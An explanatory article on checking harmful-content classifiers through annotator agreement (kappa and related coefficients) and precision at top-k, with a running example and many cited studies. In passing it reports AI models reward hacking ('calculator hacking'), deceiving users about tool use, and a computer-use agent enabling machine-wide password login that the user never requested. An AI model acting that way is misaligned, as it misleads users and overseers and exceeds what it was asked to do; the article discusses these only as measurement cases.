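# Annotator agreement and precision at top-k as checks on harmful-content classifiers

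## Flags, scores and human labels

A harmful-content classifier is a program, usually a machine-learning model, that estimates whether a text, image or conversation breaks a policy, the written rules that say which content counts as harmful. Social networks run classifiers on users' posts, and AI companies run them on what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. Both have far too much material for people to read, so they use the classifier to pick out the small part that may need attention. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers who use the company's classifier, suggests filtering that content, sending it to a person for review, or acting against the account that submitted it.

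To find out whether a classifier picks the right items, a developer needs annotators, who are people, or language models in their place, that label items under the policy. Two checks are common. In one, several annotators label the same items and the developer measures how far they agree, usually with a statistic called kappa. In the other, annotators read the k items that the classifier rates most likely to be harmful, and the developer calculates the share that really are, which is called precision at top-k.

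Kappa and precision at a cutoff are both older than content moderation. Kappa comes from psychology and from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts in the social sciences. Precision at a cutoff comes from search engine evaluation, which goes back to experiments on library indexes that the librarian Cyril Cleverdon began at Cranfield, England, in the 1950s.

### From an item to a ranked list

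A classifier first gives each item a score, a number that is higher when the classifier rates the item more likely to be harmful. Many classifiers give a separate score for each type of harm. A sample result in OpenAI's documentation has scores of 0.95 for hate, 0.12 for violence, 0.08 for self-harm and 0.03 for sexual content. It also has a "true" for hate and a "false" for each of the others. The "true" is a flag, which means that the item may break the policy.

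An item is flagged when its score reaches a set threshold. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier from the company Reflection that gives each item 14 scores between 0 and 1 and flags the item if any score is at least 0.5. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. The developers tell users to treat the default of 0.5 as a starting point and to choose their own threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

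A team can also work without a threshold by sorting the whole collection by score and reading from the top until the reviewers run out of time. An item is then flagged if it ranks high enough. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which deals with choosing language-model answers for review, points out that under a fixed review capacity only the order of the scores matters. Halving every score would leave the same items at the top. So a classifier whose 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of harm can still produce a good list. Ties at the cutoff need a rule, and *Auditing the Judge* fills the remaining places at random and averages the results over the possible draws.

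The two methods can give quite different sets of flags. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) runs seven classifiers on user comments with both methods. One uses each classifier's usual threshold (0.6 for a toxicity model called Detoxify), and the other sets the threshold so that the classifier flags the same share of comments as the reference labels do. The second method compares the classifiers more fairly, but it requires knowing how common the harm is, which a team searching a new collection usually doesn't know.

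### What users post and what a model writes

The harm a social network post does depends a good deal on how many people see it. Meta's *Prevalence* explains that the company measures violations on Facebook and Instagram by counting views, because people may see one violating post a thousand times and another never.

In a conversation with an AI assistant, the user's request or the assistant's response can be harmful. If a user asks for instructions for a chemical weapon and the assistant refuses, only the request is harmful. Reflection's classifier therefore scores requests and responses separately, and OpenAI offers developers moderation scores for both the input to a model and the text it generates.

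Some harms that models cause have no counterpart among posts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. Their categories include disallowed content, such as sexual material, and misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about using a tool. Annotators can recognise a slur by reading it, but to label a deception about tool use they have to know what the model did.

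### A running example

A hypothetical company has a log of 100,000 conversations between users and its AI assistant, 300 of which break its policy. Two classifiers, A and B, have each scored every conversation, but the company only has enough reviewers to read 200. It has to decide which classifier's scores to use to choose those 200.

This is a discovery task, a search for rare harmful items in a large collection of which people can read only a small part. If the reviewers drew their 200 conversations at random, they would find 0.6 harmful ones on average, so most likely one or none. If a perfect classifier chose the 200, all of them would be harmful, and another 100 harmful conversations would still go unread. The company does not know that there are 300 harmful conversations, but the example specifies the number so that we can judge whether the measures are accurate.

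Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful, here 300 out of 100,000, or 0.3%. That is somewhat high for a real service. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and adult nudity and sexual activity at 0.07–0.08%. One of the model misbehaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked, "calculator hacking", occurred at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 in GPT-5.4's traffic. It is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing what the trainers intended.

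Such figures mean little without their denominator. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users active in a given week but only 0.01% of messages. The running example always uses conversations as the denominator.

### Precision and recall

To measure a classifier, a developer compares its flags with reference labels. A reference label is an item's final label, after annotators have voted or gone through adjudication. Adjudication settles a disagreement by discussion or with a further reviewer. Meta, for instance, may have two people review a sampled post and bring in a third as a tiebreaker. Each item then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the classifier flagged it and whether its reference label is harmful.

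| | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **No flag** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

With the letters standing for the number of items in each cell:

- Prevalence = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are harmful
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of all harmful items that the classifier flags

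*Evaluation & Result Summaries* (Schütze, 2013), a set of lecture slides on search engines, gives an example with proportions roughly like those a harmful-content classifier faces. In a collection of 1,000,120 documents, 80 are relevant to the search. The engine returns 60 documents, 20 of which are relevant, so its precision is 20/60, or one third, and its recall is 20/80, or one quarter. The same calculations apply to a classifier, with harmful documents in place of relevant ones and flagged documents in place of returned ones.

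A classifier can easily score well on recall or precision alone. If it flags everything, its recall is 100%, but its precision is only as high as the prevalence of harmful content. If it flags only its highest-scoring item, it may well have 100% precision while missing nearly all the harmful content. OpenAI describes the same trade-off in its own monitoring, where it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall.

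Developers often combine precision and recall into one number, F1, their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low. But F1 describes a classifier at only one threshold, and classifiers that score about the same at one threshold can differ widely at another. Ovalle and colleagues compared their Reflection classifier with the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on harmful user requests. At the default settings, their F1 scores were almost equal, at 88.8% and 88.5%. The team then set stricter thresholds, like those a team with few reviewers would use, so that each model flagged at most 5% of the safe requests. Reflection's classifier still caught 78.6% of the harmful requests, while DeepSeek caught 46.6%. The team attributes this gap to the way reasoning models' scores cluster near 0 or 1, so that raising the threshold discards many real violations along with the false alarms.

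### Why accuracy is useless for rare harm

Accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier gets right, (TP + TN) divided by the total. In the running example, a classifier that flags nothing is right about the 99,700 harmless conversations and wrong about the 300 harmful ones, so it is 99.7% accurate despite missing all the harmful content.

In Schütze's case, the engine is right about 1,000,020 documents: the 20 it correctly returned and the million it correctly left out. An engine that returned nothing would be right about 1,000,040, so it would have higher accuracy than one that found a quarter of the relevant documents. Compared with flagging nothing, each correct flag adds one right answer and each false flag takes one away, so flagging improves accuracy only when more than half of the flags are correct. That standard is far too strict for a search where a missed item could be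 a suicide plan, since reviewers may gladly read three harmless conversations to find one that contains such a plan.

In *Do You See What I See?*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó (2021) call figures such as "99.9% accuracy" practically meaningless for harmful content. They add that even a true error rate of 0.1% can mean tens or hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions on a large service.

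Precision depends on how common harmful content is in the collection where it is measured, so a high figure from one collection may not hold in another. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a study commissioned by a software company, tested a commercial text-safety service on synthetic messages, about half of them harmful. On English messages about social engineering (manipulating people into handing over money or access), the service flagged 92.5% of the harmful messages and 4.3% of the harmless ones, for a precision of 95.7%. If a classifier with those same two rates ran over the 100,000 conversations of the running example, it would flag about 278 of the 300 harmful conversations and about 4,287 of the 99,700 harmless ones, for a precision of about 6%.

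In general, with recall r, prevalence p, and f for the false-positive rate (the share of harmless items that the classifier flags):

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

When p is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is very small too. Most of the harmless messages in Tuzhykov's sets were written to resemble the harmful ones, so the false-positive rate on everyday traffic could be much lower than 4.3%. It would have to be about 0.3% for even half of the flags in the running example to be correct.

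*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports that a hate detector flagged about 0.010% of the material in logs of real AI chats, and that only 1.3% of those flags were correct. Meta, by contrast, reports that its enforcement decisions had a precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in the first half of 2026. Those decisions may come after further review, and the figures don't measure recall.

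### The two questions

The columns of the two-by-two table depend on reference labels, which come from annotators. Validating a classifier's flags therefore means checking whether other competent annotators would give the same labels and whether the items at the top of the list are harmful. Kappa addresses the first question by measuring how far the annotators' agreement exceeds what chance would produce, and precision at top-k addresses the second.

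Precision at top-k can be no more reliable than the human labels used to calculate it. Suppose two annotators with the same training and policy read a classifier's ten highest-scoring conversations, and one labels six of them harmful while the other labels four harmful. The classifier's precision is 60% by the first annotator's labels and 40% by the second's. High agreement does not by itself show that the classifier is precise, because both annotators could label all ten conversations harmless, which would make its precision 0%.

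Disagreement of this kind is common, even among experts. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's responses in mental-health conversations were desirable. Some work on review budgets ignores such disagreement. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), for example, explicitly assumes that reviewers' labels are perfectly correct, to keep the rest of its model clear. That is reasonable in a theoretical model, but a developer who reports the precision of a real classifier makes the same assumption, often without saying so.

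How much the assumption matters depends on what the developer wants to know. Search engine researchers have tested this by scoring the same systems twice, using a different judge's labels each time. *Assessing relevance*, a section of the textbook *Introduction to Information Retrieval* (2008), reports that the choice of judge can change the scores considerably but generally has little effect on which system scores higher. If that held for harmful content, the company in the running example could rely on its annotators' labels to choose between A and B, even if it doubted the precision measured for either one. But it might not hold. If A tends to rank blatant violations at the top and B tends to rank borderline ones there, a change of annotator will move B's precision much more than A's, and may change which classifier scores higher.

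## How annotators label model outputs for harm

Since the choice of annotator may decide whether A or B looks more precise, the company needs a procedure that produces labels that depend as little as possible on who assigns them. Usually, a team turns the policy into detailed instructions, decides what annotators will label and what else they will see, and trains them on practice items. Several annotators then label the same items separately, and the team combines their answers into reference labels. Errors can occur at every step, and they are often hard to detect from the finished labels.

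### Turning the policy into a codebook

Policies tend to be worded too broadly to apply directly to a conversation. A codebook breaks the policy into yes-or-no questions for annotators, with definitions, exceptions, and examples of content that does and does not qualify.

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derived rules of this sort for 13 language settings from 17 regulatory sources, such as the EU AI Act. A language model extracted rules from each article, split those that contained several ideas, merged those that overlapped and sorted the remaining rules into risk categories. This produced 10 rules for Turkish and 157 for Chinese. Legal professionals rated how faithfully the rules preserved the source texts, giving them an average of 4.4 out of 5.

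The instructions for those professionals include an example of a bad rule. The regulation forbids providers to disclose personal data without explicit consent, but the rule is only that systems should "generally protect sensitive information". Because the rule omits the consent requirement, annotators would have to guess what counts as a violation. Their guesses would differ, and the team might blame the annotators for a fault in the rule.

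Guidelines also need to state exceptions carefully. *Harm is not Universal* (Xu, Thieme and colleagues, 2026) gives guidelines for AI-generated images of two groups, people who are blind or have low vision and people with dwarfism. One rule forbids blindfolds, which image models often add to blind people going about their day, but allows them in sports. Without that exception, annotators would disagree about sports images because some would apply the rule literally while others would consider its purpose.

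Category names can also mislead. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) merged several collections of harmful prompts into one Arabic safety benchmark. In one collection, the prompts filed under "politically sensitive topics" were defamation. In another, the team treated a category with almost the same name as harmless. They also left out "specialized advice", such as unqualified medical advice, because a disclaimer can make such a response acceptable and automated classifiers can't judge disclaimers reliably. That makes the remaining categories easier to measure, but the benchmark no longer covers bad medical advice.

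The number of labels also affects how often annotators agree. When two experts labelled chatbot responses for the same benchmark, they agreed on 85.8% of them with two safety labels and on 78.1% with three. A middle label lets annotators mark doubtful cases, but it also creates a second boundary for them to disagree about.

### Choosing the unit and the context

The unit is whatever receives a single label, which can be a prompt, a response, a whole conversation or everything an agent does during a task. In the running example, the unit is the conversation because A and B score conversations.

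The company could instead ask annotators to label each message, and count a conversation as harmful if any message in it is labelled harmful. But if an annotator wrongly labels 1% of harmless messages as harmful, and the mistakes are independent, a harmless conversation of 50 messages has about a 40% chance of being counted as harmful. Labelling the conversation as a whole avoids this, though an annotator who skims a long conversation may miss the only harmful message in it.

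Annotators seem to find responses harder to label than prompts. Zhao and colleagues sampled 20 items of each type in each language and had ten people label each item. The dataset's own labels came from five language models. Individual annotators matched those labels on 88.1% of "seed" queries (the simplest requests), 82.8% of queries rewritten to look legitimate, and 72.6% of responses. In a study by Abdelnasser and colleagues, two annotators agreed on the harmfulness of 94.4% of prompts but only 85.8% of responses.

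Neither comparison isolates the effect of labelling responses rather than requests. Zhao's team wrote its responses to be close to the line between safe and unsafe, and at least one classifier had flagged about half of the responses in the Arabic sample. Still, a plausible reason for the gap is that the aim of a request is often clear from one sentence, whereas annotators labelling a response must decide whether its details would help someone do harm.

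An annotator labeling an agent's behavior has to see the user's request, the state of the computer and the agent's actions together, because the harm may not be in any single step. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies computer-use agents, which are models that operate a computer much as a person would. Its system rewords ordinary tasks, keeping them harmless, until an agent does something unsafe. In one case, the user wants an account with restricted access, and the agent turns on password login for the whole machine, which makes it easier to attack. Changing a login setting is routine, and it counts as harm here only because the user didn't ask for it.

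The team also wanted to separate harmful plans from slips, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save". Annotators need the agent's written reasoning to tell them apart, but one of the agents, OpenAI's Operator, didn't output any. Even when an agent does, the text may not reflect how it chose its actions. Two annotators could therefore label the same deleted file differently if only one of them had seen the reasoning.

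Context can matter just as much for a single image. Under the dwarfism guidelines of Xu and colleagues, a picture with no people in it is a violation, which makes sense because the prompts asked for people with dwarfism. An annotator who saw only a picture of an empty kitchen, without the prompt, would have no reason to object to it.

### Training and pilot rounds

Before labelling starts, annotators usually study the codebook, label some practice items and discuss their differences. Even highly qualified annotators can still disagree widely after this training. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going over the rating scales and discussing practice examples, then rated 360 chatbot responses to messages about mental health. By the usual standard for such studies, the reliability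 of their ratings was poor for every quality they rated.

A pilot round can reveal this in time if it measures agreement on items the annotators haven't yet discussed. After debating ten examples for an hour, annotators will agree about those ten but may still disagree about new ones.

For rare harms, the company should also take many of the pilot items from the top of A's and B's lists. If it drew 100 of its conversations at random, there would be a 74% chance that none was harmful. Annotators could then agree perfectly by labeling everything harmless, and learn nothing about the policy's difficult cases. Agreement on items from the top of the lists is a poor guide to agreement on ordinary conversations, but the reviewers won't be reading those.

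### Labelling independently and blind

Annotators should label without seeing each other's answers or the classifier's score. People tend to defer to a colleague who has already decided. Similarly, an annotator who sees a score of 0.97 next to a borderline conversation may label it harmful because of the score, which makes the classifier look more precise than it is.

Hiding the score isn't enough if annotators know that a classifier flagged everything in front of them. To compare A and B fairly, the company could shuffle the two lists together, remove anything that shows which classifier chose each conversation, and mix in some low-scoring ones. A conversation on both lists needs labelling only once. However, each low-scoring conversation uses up one of the 200 readings.

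Studies often hide some of the information that could sway annotators, but not all of it. The two annotators who checked prompts for Abdelnasser and colleagues couldn't see each other's decisions, but both saw the category the team had already proposed and only had to confirm or reject it. They gave the same answer 94.2% of the time. They would probably have agreed less if each had chosen freely among the eleven categories, because seeing the same suggestion makes two people more likely to give the same answer.

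Annotators sometimes can't work blind because they are reviewing the classifier's reasoning as well as its verdict. Jones and colleagues used an automatic evaluator to decide which agent runs were unsafe, and three researchers reviewed a sample of its decisions. By majority vote, they confirmed 79.5% of the runs it flagged. Jones and colleagues call this a true positive rate, but it is precision, the share of flagged items that people confirm. The researchers counted a run as confirmed only if the evaluator was right on four points: what happened, whether it was harmful, what the user wanted and what the agent's reasoning showed. Some of the other 20.5% may therefore have been harmful runs that the evaluator explained badly.

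Precision was much lower when the team tested Claude 4.5 Opus on the 30 operating-system tasks that had led a weaker model to do the most harm. In one version of this test, the automatic evaluator reported unsafe behaviour for 93.3% of the tasks, but human reviewers confirmed it for only 56.7%.

The researchers also read 50 runs that the evaluator had marked as harmless and agreed with all but one of those decisions (98%). With a sample that small, the true error rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 10%. If the evaluator marked thousands of runs as harmless, hundreds of them could be harmful.

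Teams add attention checks, which are items with an obvious answer, to catch annotators who click without reading. Zhao and colleagues also screened annotators beforehand, admitting only workers with high approval ratings on the recruitment site Prolific. If a check uses a debatable item, it can remove careful annotators who disagree with the team. The remaining annotators then agree more, which makes the labels look better than they are.

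Automatic screening for repetitive answers can also discard careful ratings. One of the psychiatrists in the mental-health study gave 332 of the 360 responses the same rating, 2 out of 5, for how clear the chatbot had been about its limits. A program looking for inattentive workers might well have discarded those ratings. But the psychiatrist explained in an interview that a response earned a high rating only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and very few did.

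### Voting and adjudication

Once several annotators have labelled an item, the team must combine their answers into one reference label. A majority vote is the simplest way, and it works well against random mistakes. If three annotators are each right 85% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time.

Annotators' mistakes aren't independent. In Zhao and colleagues' data, individual annotators matched the dataset's label on 72.6% of responses, and the majority of the ten annotators matched it on 82.7%, with ties counted as failures. If every response had been equally hard and all ten people had erred independently, the majority would have matched about 89%. The shortfall suggests that the disagreement is concentrated on particular responses, where most people disagree with the dataset's label. Asking ten more people about those responses would mostly confirm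 that the human majority and the models disagree, without showing which is right.

Those figures also leave out many of the hardest cases. Before the human annotators saw any items, the team discarded those on which fewer than four of the five language models agreed. This makes the labels cleaner, but a company can't discard the difficult conversations in its own log.

Adjudication adds a further review of disputed items. Abdelnasser and colleagues had two experts label each of their 1,440 chatbot responses and a third person settle the 204 on which the experts disagreed. So for 14% of the set, the reference label depends on one person's judgement of a case that had divided two experts. The best classifier in the study matched 84.7% of the reference labels, and the two experts had agreed with each other on 85.8% of the responses. Some of the classifier's apparent errors may therefore be cases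 that a different adjudicator would have settled in its favour.

An adjudicator normally sees only the disagreements, so if both annotators give an item the same wrong label, the error isn't corrected. When annotators settle disputes by discussion instead, the more senior or confident person may win regardless of the policy. Teams can limit the damage by storing the original votes with the final label, so that users of the data can tell unanimous decisions from disputed ones.

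### When one annotator is enough

Labelling everything twice doubles the work, so many teams stop double-labelling once they've shown that their annotators agree. Abdelnasser and colleagues had two native Arabic-speaking safety experts both label a random sample of 500 from their 10,754 prompts. The experts' kappas ranged from 0.82 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The team then had one of the two experts label each remaining prompt, which reduced the total work by 47.7% compared with labelling every prompt twice.

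The sample gives a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong because only one expert labeled each of the other 10,254 prompts. The experts disagreed about whether a prompt was harmful in 28 of the 500 sampled cases, or 5.6%. At the same rate, a second expert would have disputed about 570 of the other labels. If each expert was wrong in half of those disputes, nearly 290 prompts have the wrong label, and nobody knows which ones. Any prompts that both experts would have mislabeled would add to that number.

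The decision looks reasonable for the benchmark's main purpose, which is to compare models by their average behaviour over 8,270 prompts. An error rate of around 3% won't change an average much. The sample was random, so agreement on the rest should be similar. The team also didn't rely on single annotators for the chatbot responses, where agreement was lower.

A random sample works less well for the small categories. The finished benchmark has only 106 prompts about child sexual exploitation, so a sample of 500 would have contained about five of them. That is too few to show whether the experts agree about the category, but the paper reports separate results for it. Double-labelling every prompt in the three or four smallest categories would have added only a few hundred readings to a total of more than 11,000.

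Xu and colleagues did the same with weaker evidence. They tested agreement among three experts on 100 images per group and found kappas of 0.97 for dwarfism and 0.65 for blindness and low vision. They then assigned one expert to each image for both groups. A kappa of 0.65 meant that two experts gave different labels to about one image in six. Abdelnasser's team had a slightly higher kappa, 0.71, for its chatbot responses and still used two experts and an adjudicator. Researchers evidently have no accepted kappa above which a second annotator is unnecessary.

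The company with 200 readings faces the same choice on a smaller scale. It can label 100 conversations twice, or label 200 once and learn nothing about agreement. It could also label 40 conversations twice and 120 once, which would cover 160. It should spread the 40 over the whole project, because annotators' standards can drift as they read.

### Applying a rule or reporting a judgement

How a team should respond to disagreement depends on what it asked the annotators to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two approaches. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply a rule even if they disagree with it. In descriptive labelling, they say what they themselves find harmful.

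Zhao and colleagues used the prescriptive approach. They gave annotators a text and a rule, and told them to answer "no" if the text followed the rule or had nothing to do with it. An annotator who found a text vile but couldn't see how it broke the rule had to answer "no". A descriptive version of the task would have asked annotators whether the text was harmful, without giving them a rule.

Under prescriptive labelling, a disagreement means something has gone wrong. An annotator may have misread the text or the rule, or the rule may not cover the case. The team can adjudicate by investigating the disagreement, clarifying the codebook and settling on one label. Under descriptive labelling, both annotators can be right, because each has accurately reported their own view. If 6 out of 10 people find a joke about a religion harmful, the finding is 60%, and a single "harmful" label would discard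 the views of the other four.

A company that wants to know whether A or B finds violations of its policy needs prescriptive labels. However, annotators can agree closely on how to apply a clear rule even when the rule fails to capture what is harmful. Descriptive labels can expose such a rule, since many people will find something harmful that the policy allows. The two approaches can also be used in sequence, as Xu and colleagues did. Experts first listed harmful portrayals they found in generated images, two disability organisations helped refine the list, and annotators then applied it as a set of rules.

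If a codebook unintentionally leaves a question open, annotators answer it from their own values, and the team then treats their differences as mistakes. Something like this seems to have happened when psychiatrists rated whether chatbots were clear about their limits. One psychiatrist wanted an explicit statement that the chatbot was an AI, while another was satisfied if the response didn't present itself as therapy and suggested professional help. The second psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4 out of 5, and the first gave 163 of those a 2.

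Jafari and colleagues regard this as a conflict of values that averaging can't resolve. They're right about averaging, because a score of 3 would be neither psychiatrist's opinion. But a codebook could have removed much of this disagreement by specifying in one sentence whether a chatbot must identify itself as an AI. The psychiatrists might still have argued over whether that was a good rule, but their ratings would no longer have reflected that argument.

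### Who the annotators are

Annotators range from online workers to specialists, and the choice affects both the cost and the labels. Zhao and colleagues paid $12 an hour to people who checked texts against a rule, and $30 an hour to the legal professionals who checked the rules against the law. The mental-health study suggests that experts don't agree with each other more than non-experts do.

In the study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists rated each response on eight qualities, from empathy to the severity of possible harm, without knowing which model had written it. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which compares the differences between responses with the differences between raters. The coefficient ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 for the eight qualities, and researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor. For all the ratings together it was 0.269,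 so only about 27% of the variation in the ratings came from differences between the responses.

Interviews linked the differences in ratings to how each psychiatrist thinks about treatment, though all three views are respectable within psychiatry. The most lenient, who averaged 4.19, asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Another, who averaged 3.76, cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and objected to responses that were safe but cold. The strictest, who averaged 3.64, looked for awareness of the user's culture and circumstances.

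The psychiatrists' ratings differed by an average of 0.60 points on the five-point scale for responses that might encourage suicide, compared with 0.46 for responses about ADHD. The gap is statistically significant but small. It still complicates safety work, because suicide is the subject on which a company most needs reliable labels, and it is among those on which the experts disagreed most.

With only three raters, the study can't separate the effect of a clinical outlook from the habits of the one rater who held it. Jafari's team points out that psychiatrists also disagree about real patients. In trials of the DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders, kappas ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. A company that hires a single psychiatrist to label its conversations will get consistent labels, but another equally qualified psychiatrist might have labeled the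 same conversations quite differently.

Among non-experts, labels vary with the annotator's background. Aroyo and colleagues provided early evidence of this with DICES, a 2023 dataset in which many people of different ages, genders and ethnicities labelled the same chatbot conversations for safety. According to Jafari and colleagues' summary, the annotators disagreed substantially, and demographic factors systematically predicted how. Chatbots were far weaker then, so the share of unsafe answers in DICES is of historical interest only, but the differences between groups of annotators are less likely to be out of date.

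A majority vote can hide such differences. Suppose 80% of a company's annotators belong to one group and 20% to another, and the two groups judge a certain kind of insult differently. If the company picks three annotators at random for each conversation, the smaller group will have a majority on only about 10% of panels. The reference labels will mostly reflect the larger group's view, even if the insult targets the smaller one.

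Xu and colleagues show how much a general policy can leave out. They generated 2,400 images from everyday prompts written by members of two disability communities, blind people and people with dwarfism. Two leading harmful-image detectors passed all of the images, but under the communities' guidelines, 32.2% of the images of blind people and 37.5% of the images of people with dwarfism were harmful. Some showed blind people with metallic eyes, and others showed adults with dwarfism as toddlers or gnomes.

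The detectors missed these images because their policies didn't cover this kind of harm. They look for things like violence and sexual content, and a picture of a man with a white cane pointing at the ceiling contains neither. If annotators had labelled the images under the same policies, they might have found no errors at all. More annotators or better training wouldn't have helped.

Five researchers with long experience of working with the two communities labelled the images. Community members had written the prompts, and their organisations had checked the guidelines, but the team chose not to have them label, to spare them hundreds of demeaning pictures of people like themselves. The kappa of 0.97 therefore shows that the researchers applied the dwarfism guidelines consistently, but not that people with dwarfism would have picked out the same images.

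### What the work does to annotators

Reading harmful material for a living can make people ill. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. In 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence to help train a classifier for OpenAI. All four workers he interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally.

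Annotators who check a classifier's flags may have to read more harmful material than those who label a random sample. Harm is rare in a random sample, but a good classifier would fill most of the company's 200 places with the worst material in the log. Assigning a second annotator to each conversation exposes another person to it. Abdelnasser and colleagues labeled most of their prompts only once, which avoided 10,254 readings. A large share of these would have been of requests for help with things like violence, abuse and self-harm.

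Teams can reduce the strain on annotators by limiting hours, blurring images until the annotator chooses to look, offering counselling and letting people skip items. Annotators are most likely to skip the most disturbing conversations, which are often the ones the classifier was most right to flag. If teams count skipped conversations as harmless or leave them out, they will underestimate the classifier's precision. They should record these conversations separately and pass them to someone willing to read them.

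## How kappa and related agreement scores are calculated

Once two annotators have labelled the same items independently, a four-cell table shows how often they agreed. This invented one covers 1,000 items.

| | Annotator 2: harmful | Annotator 2: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotator 1: harmful** | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| **Annotator 1: harmless** | 50 | 500 | 550 |
| **Total** | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

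Harmful items are far more common here than in the running example, where 1,000 conversations drawn at random would include about three. A sample this balanced might come from the top of a classifier's list. The balance keeps the arithmetic simple, but it also makes the agreement scores almost equal, whereas they often differ more when harm is rare.

### From observed agreement to kappa

Observed agreement is the share of items that both annotators label the same way, here (400 + 500) / 1,000 = 0.90. That number is hard to interpret alone, because annotators who never read the items would also agree on some of them. Artstein and Poesio (2008) point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two people choosing at random, with equal odds for each label, would agree on half the items with two labels and a third with three.

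In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa as a correction for this. He estimated chance agreement by keeping each annotator's label frequencies and supposing that they labelled independently of each other. Both annotators in the table call 45% of items harmful. By chance they would both say "harmful" for 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 of the items and both say "harmless" for 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025, so chance agreement is 0.505. Then:

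kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.395 / 0.495 = 0.80

The annotators agreed on 900 items, while chance alone would produce 505 agreements. They therefore reached 395 of the 495 possible agreements beyond chance, or 80%. Two annotators can agree on a wrong label, so this doesn't mean that 80% of the labels are correct.

A kappa of 1 means the annotators agreed on every item. A kappa of 0 means they agreed as often as chance predicts, which can happen even when they aren't guessing. If one annotator uses a single label for every item and the other doesn't, observed agreement always equals chance agreement, so kappa is 0. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), in which pairs of annotators checked the stages of an automated system for tracking AI harms, reports kappas of 0.000 that arose this way. If both annotators use the same single label for every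 item, chance agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

A kappa below 0 means the annotators agreed less often than chance predicts. If Annotator 2 had mixed up the "harmful" and "harmless" buttons throughout, observed agreement would fall to 0.10, chance agreement would be 0.495, and kappa would be −0.78. A value that low suggests a mistake of this kind, while a value just below 0 may only reflect a small sample.

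Chance agreement also depends on the number of labels. Abdelnasser and colleagues had two experts label 500 prompts. The experts agreed on whether a prompt was harmful 94.4% of the time, for a kappa of 0.82. They agreed on the final label, which had 12 options, only 91.0% of the time, but kappa was higher, at 0.89. The published figures imply that chance agreement was about 0.69 for the two-way decision and 0.20 for the 12-way one. The team therefore warns against comparing the two kappas directly.

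### Other models of chance

Nobody observes chance agreement directly. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a textbook chapter, argues that Cohen's product of frequencies is a probability of agreement only if the annotators label independently, which competent annotators reading the same items don't do. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, treat chance agreement as a baseline that depends on the statistician's model. Several other coefficients use the same formula as kappa but model chance differently.

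Scott's pi, from 1955, pools the two annotators' labels to calculate chance agreement. If q is the share of all labels that are "harmful", chance agreement is q² + (1 − q)². In the balanced table q is 0.45, so pi equals kappa. The two coefficients differ when one annotator is stricter, and Artstein and Poesio show that kappa is never lower than pi. If all 100 disagreements were items that only Annotator 1 called harmful, pi would stay at 0.798 but kappa would rise from 0.798 to 0.800. That rise is odd for a measure of agreement, because one annotator has become systematically stricter than the other.

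The gap between kappa and pi is usually small. In the textbook chapter's example, two annotators agree on 75 of 100 subjects. One puts 55 subjects in the first category and the other puts 40 there, which gives a kappa of 0.51 and a pi of 0.50. Pi suits a company that treats its annotators as interchangeable members of a larger pool, while kappa describes two particular people with their own habits.

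A simpler model gives every label the same probability, so chance agreement with two labels is always 0.5. The resulting coefficient, called PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) among other names, is 0.80 for the balanced table. Its weakness is that unused labels can raise it. If the codebook had included a third label, "unclear", that neither annotator chose, chance agreement would fall to a third and the coefficient would rise to 0.85.

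The statistician Kilem Gwet based AC1 on a different idea, that annotators label some items at random and the rest for good reasons. Honda and Ohyama (2020), in *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, explain the derivation. If at least one of two annotators picks a label at random with even odds, they have a 1/2 chance of agreeing. The data can't reveal how often this happens, so Gwet approximated it by 4q(1 − q), which is 1 when the labels are evenly split and 0 when they are all the same. Multiplying the two gives:

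chance agreement for AC1 = 2q(1 − q) = 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.495

AC1 is then (0.90 − 0.495) / (1 − 0.495) = 0.80.

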